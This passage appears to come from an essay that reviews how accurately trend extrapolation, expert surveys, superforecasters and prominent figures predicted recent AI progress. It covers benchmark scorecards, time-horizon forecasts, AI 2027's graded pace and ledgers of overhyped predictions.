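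The same method can give a rough forecast for AI. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. Their measure of this noise, K, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in the natural logarithm. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, its logarithm rises by 1.19 a year, which suggests a K of 0.92. The central forecast is then a rise of 11.9 over ten years, with a typical error of about 6.0 if the forecast is based on seven years of data. A tenfold gain in time horizon requires a rise of 2.3.

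On these figures, the chance of at least a tenfold gain by 2036 is about 92%. Halving the noise would raise it to 99%. This applies the method well outside the data it was tested on, because time horizon is not a cost and has grown faster than any technology in the sample improved. The test allows for the sudden changes of trend that the 53 technologies went through. But Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that were not clearly improving, such as nuclear power, whose cost per unit of electricity rose. If governments restricted AI severely, nuclear power might be a better comparison than the transistor.

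Another common method, Wright's law, links cost to the total number of units ever made instead of to time. It offers little independent confirmation, because when one of the two methods goes badly wrong, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount (*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, 2017).

### Forecasts by people over three to six years

Expert forecasts are not clearly more accurate than a trend line. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, which were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They also note that experts may have a stake in the result or copy one another.

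AI researchers did better in a 2016 survey that asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that they had been about right overall. AI had started to write school essays, but it could not yet fold laundry or beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

The largest test so far began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and far more accurate than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than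 individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

The forecasters were most surprised by AI. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. As yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

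The same forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so a general habit of expecting too little from technology cannot explain their errors on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

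### Benjamin Todd's review of 18 months

The writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He included his own forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel, and these were bolder than most.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
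| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panelists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

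Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. He gives two reasons why his forecast was too slow. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. Scores in the lower part of an S-shaped curve grow by multiplication, so a step that takes a model from 2% to 4% is the same size as one that takes it from 10% to about 20%. He had expected each such step to add only about two points.

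According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Time horizon forecasts can go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

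Todd's ranking of the groups may not last. In the same survey, superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. AI may have reached that horizon already, which would make both dates too late. Time horizons at 80% success have been about a fifth as long as those at 50%, so GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of a work week would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly eight hours. Todd may also have overcorrected in forecasting the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026. His median was $225 billion, which he now thinks could be too high.

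### Forecasters who got the benchmarks right

A group with bolder expectations did well over a single year. Epoch AI scored the forecasts that 421 people had made for 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of these forecasters expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
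| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but some participants answered after OpenAI announced, partway through the survey, that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score already exceeded earlier participants' median forecast for the end of 2025, and later participants gave much higher answers.

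Revenue was the largest miss, and even forecasters who were unusually confident about AI underestimated it. Many expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They may have started from an outdated figure, because the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. However, Epoch AI calculates that tripling a more recent figure would still have given too low a forecast, at $19.2 billion.

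### A famous mathematics problem, 28 years early

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. He counts one of the prize problems as solved in September 2026, when OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and he writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

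Forecasters closer to the event also thought it unlikely. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts that closed a year before the result, gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2027. On Todd's count, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. Todd's own forecast, 7% by December 2027, scores 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, though Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

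The experts also disagreed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives 60% as their forecast for 2040, but a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). An average does not show such a split, and in this case the quarter who gave the highest chances were closest to the truth.

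Dates such as 2054 are also less exact than they look. In earlier rounds of the researchers' survey, each participant gave a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of all occupations being fully automatable only by 2116, 69 years later. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, since an occupation consists of tasks. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before. Differences this large make such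 forecasts a poor guide to any particular decade.

### Cotra's forecast and *AI 2027*

Forecasts of time horizon have also become outdated quickly. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The best model at the time could do five-hour tasks, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year-end. She allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

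Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. That was half of what Cotra had forecast for the end of the year, with ten months remaining, though the estimate was very uncertain. The model had also solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once. By early March Cotra considered her forecast much too low and guessed that the time horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

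By October, GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about 40 hours, above her original guess of 24 and at the top of her range. Her revised guess may be too high, because a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours in October would reach only about 65 hours by the end of December. But METR changed its tasks in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), the best-known bold forecast, describes how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since stressed that 2027 was the year they considered most likely, and that their median dates were later. The most likely year can easily be several years before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

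The AI 2027 scenario can't be given a Brier score because it doesn't assign probabilities, so its creators measured how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. At a pace of 65%, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 18 and a half months in reality. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated the pace at about 65% in February and about 75% after more data came in. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August. At that pace, the events of the scenario's last month would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029.

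That is a good record for such an extreme forecast, and Todd considers it one of the most accurate. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the overall grade depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over groups of related predictions gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over single predictions gave 75% to 84%.

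People who made the same accurate forecast can also disagree widely about what comes next. In August the three forecasters estimated when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's 80% range ended in 2030 and Lifland's in 2070. By November, after METR's study of Anthropic, both thought AI would probably surpass human researchers in 2027.

### Forecasts that promised too much

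Public ledgers of famous predictions give the opposite impression from Todd's review. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 12 forecasts in August, five of which had a result. One was right, and the other four had predicted too much too soon.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Right |
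| AI makes radiologists unnecessary by about 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton | Wrong |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Wrong |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei | Wrong |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman | Wrong |

Hinton, who had helped build AlexNet, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Instead, the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage, which following his advice would have made worse. The ledger's score for this forecast is based on demand for radiologists, so it does not show whether a program reads some scans better than a doctor.

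Musk's forecast has the same fault as Son's, since there is no agreed test for being smarter than any human. The forecasts about code and agents are easier to define, and they fit Todd's observation that company leaders are often right about the direction but too early. A delay of a year hardly matters to a forecast for 2036. The forecast about radiologists is a more serious warning, because seven years of rapid progress in image recognition did not reduce their number.

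Several years ago, Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a forecasting tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus. The analysis found a similar split. Participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### How far the scorecards can be trusted

The ledger and Todd's review reach opposite conclusions largely because they cover different forecasts. The ledger's editors look for the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. Todd relies heavily on surveys, where the median answer is usually cautious, and on benchmarks, where progress has been fastest. The ledger also has only five results, so a correct sixth would raise its success rate from 20% to 33%. A fair comparison would use a list of questions chosen before anyone knew the answers, as LEAP and the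 2022 tournament did.

Even a long list can contain fewer independent tests than it seems to. Epoch AI notes that scores on several benchmarks in the AI Digest survey rise and fall together, probably because they depend on the same general ability. A forecaster surprised by one unusually good model would miss on all of them because of a single mistake.

Another weakness of benchmarks is that developers train for them. Anthropic often listed SWE-bench Verified first when it announced new models, and some people's jobs consist of raising such scores. A few forecasters predicted high scores for this reason. Their forecasts could be accurate but still not be much evidence of how well AI repairs software that isn't in a benchmark. RE-Bench has tidy tasks with quick feedback, so a score above the human level does not mean that AI can replace a company's researchers.

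Economic effects have been closer to what cautious people expected. Most forecasters, including Todd, predicted no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he finds that they were right. Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the speed the optimists predict, but more useful at the speed the sceptics predict. AI revenue, however, has exceeded both groups' predictions. This is consistent with a small economic effect, because $100 billion a year is enormous for two young companies but only about 0.3% of American output.

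The most serious limit is the short period covered, since eighteen months is only 15% of a decade. In that period, AI companies could still draw on spare chips and existing power stations. Computing power may grow more slowly around 2030, and a forecaster who was right to expect fast growth in 2026 has not yet been tested on those years. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

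The LEAP experts have underestimated short-term AI progress, but they still don't forecast early dates for much more capable AI. In spring 2026, their median date for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at desk work was 2050, assuming it arrives this century, with a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. They may be underestimating progress again, or they may be right that the last steps will take much longer than the recent ones.

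The short record of forecasts is more useful for judging a tenfold gain in time horizon than for judging more distant goals. The leading models' time horizons grew far more than tenfold between February 2025 and October 2026, within the period the scorecards cover, so the forecast requires only another tenfold gain. The scorecards contain no comparable precedent for a tenfold gain in economic output per worker.

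The next large set of results from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' Brier score on the question will be 0.98 and the experts' will be 0.83.
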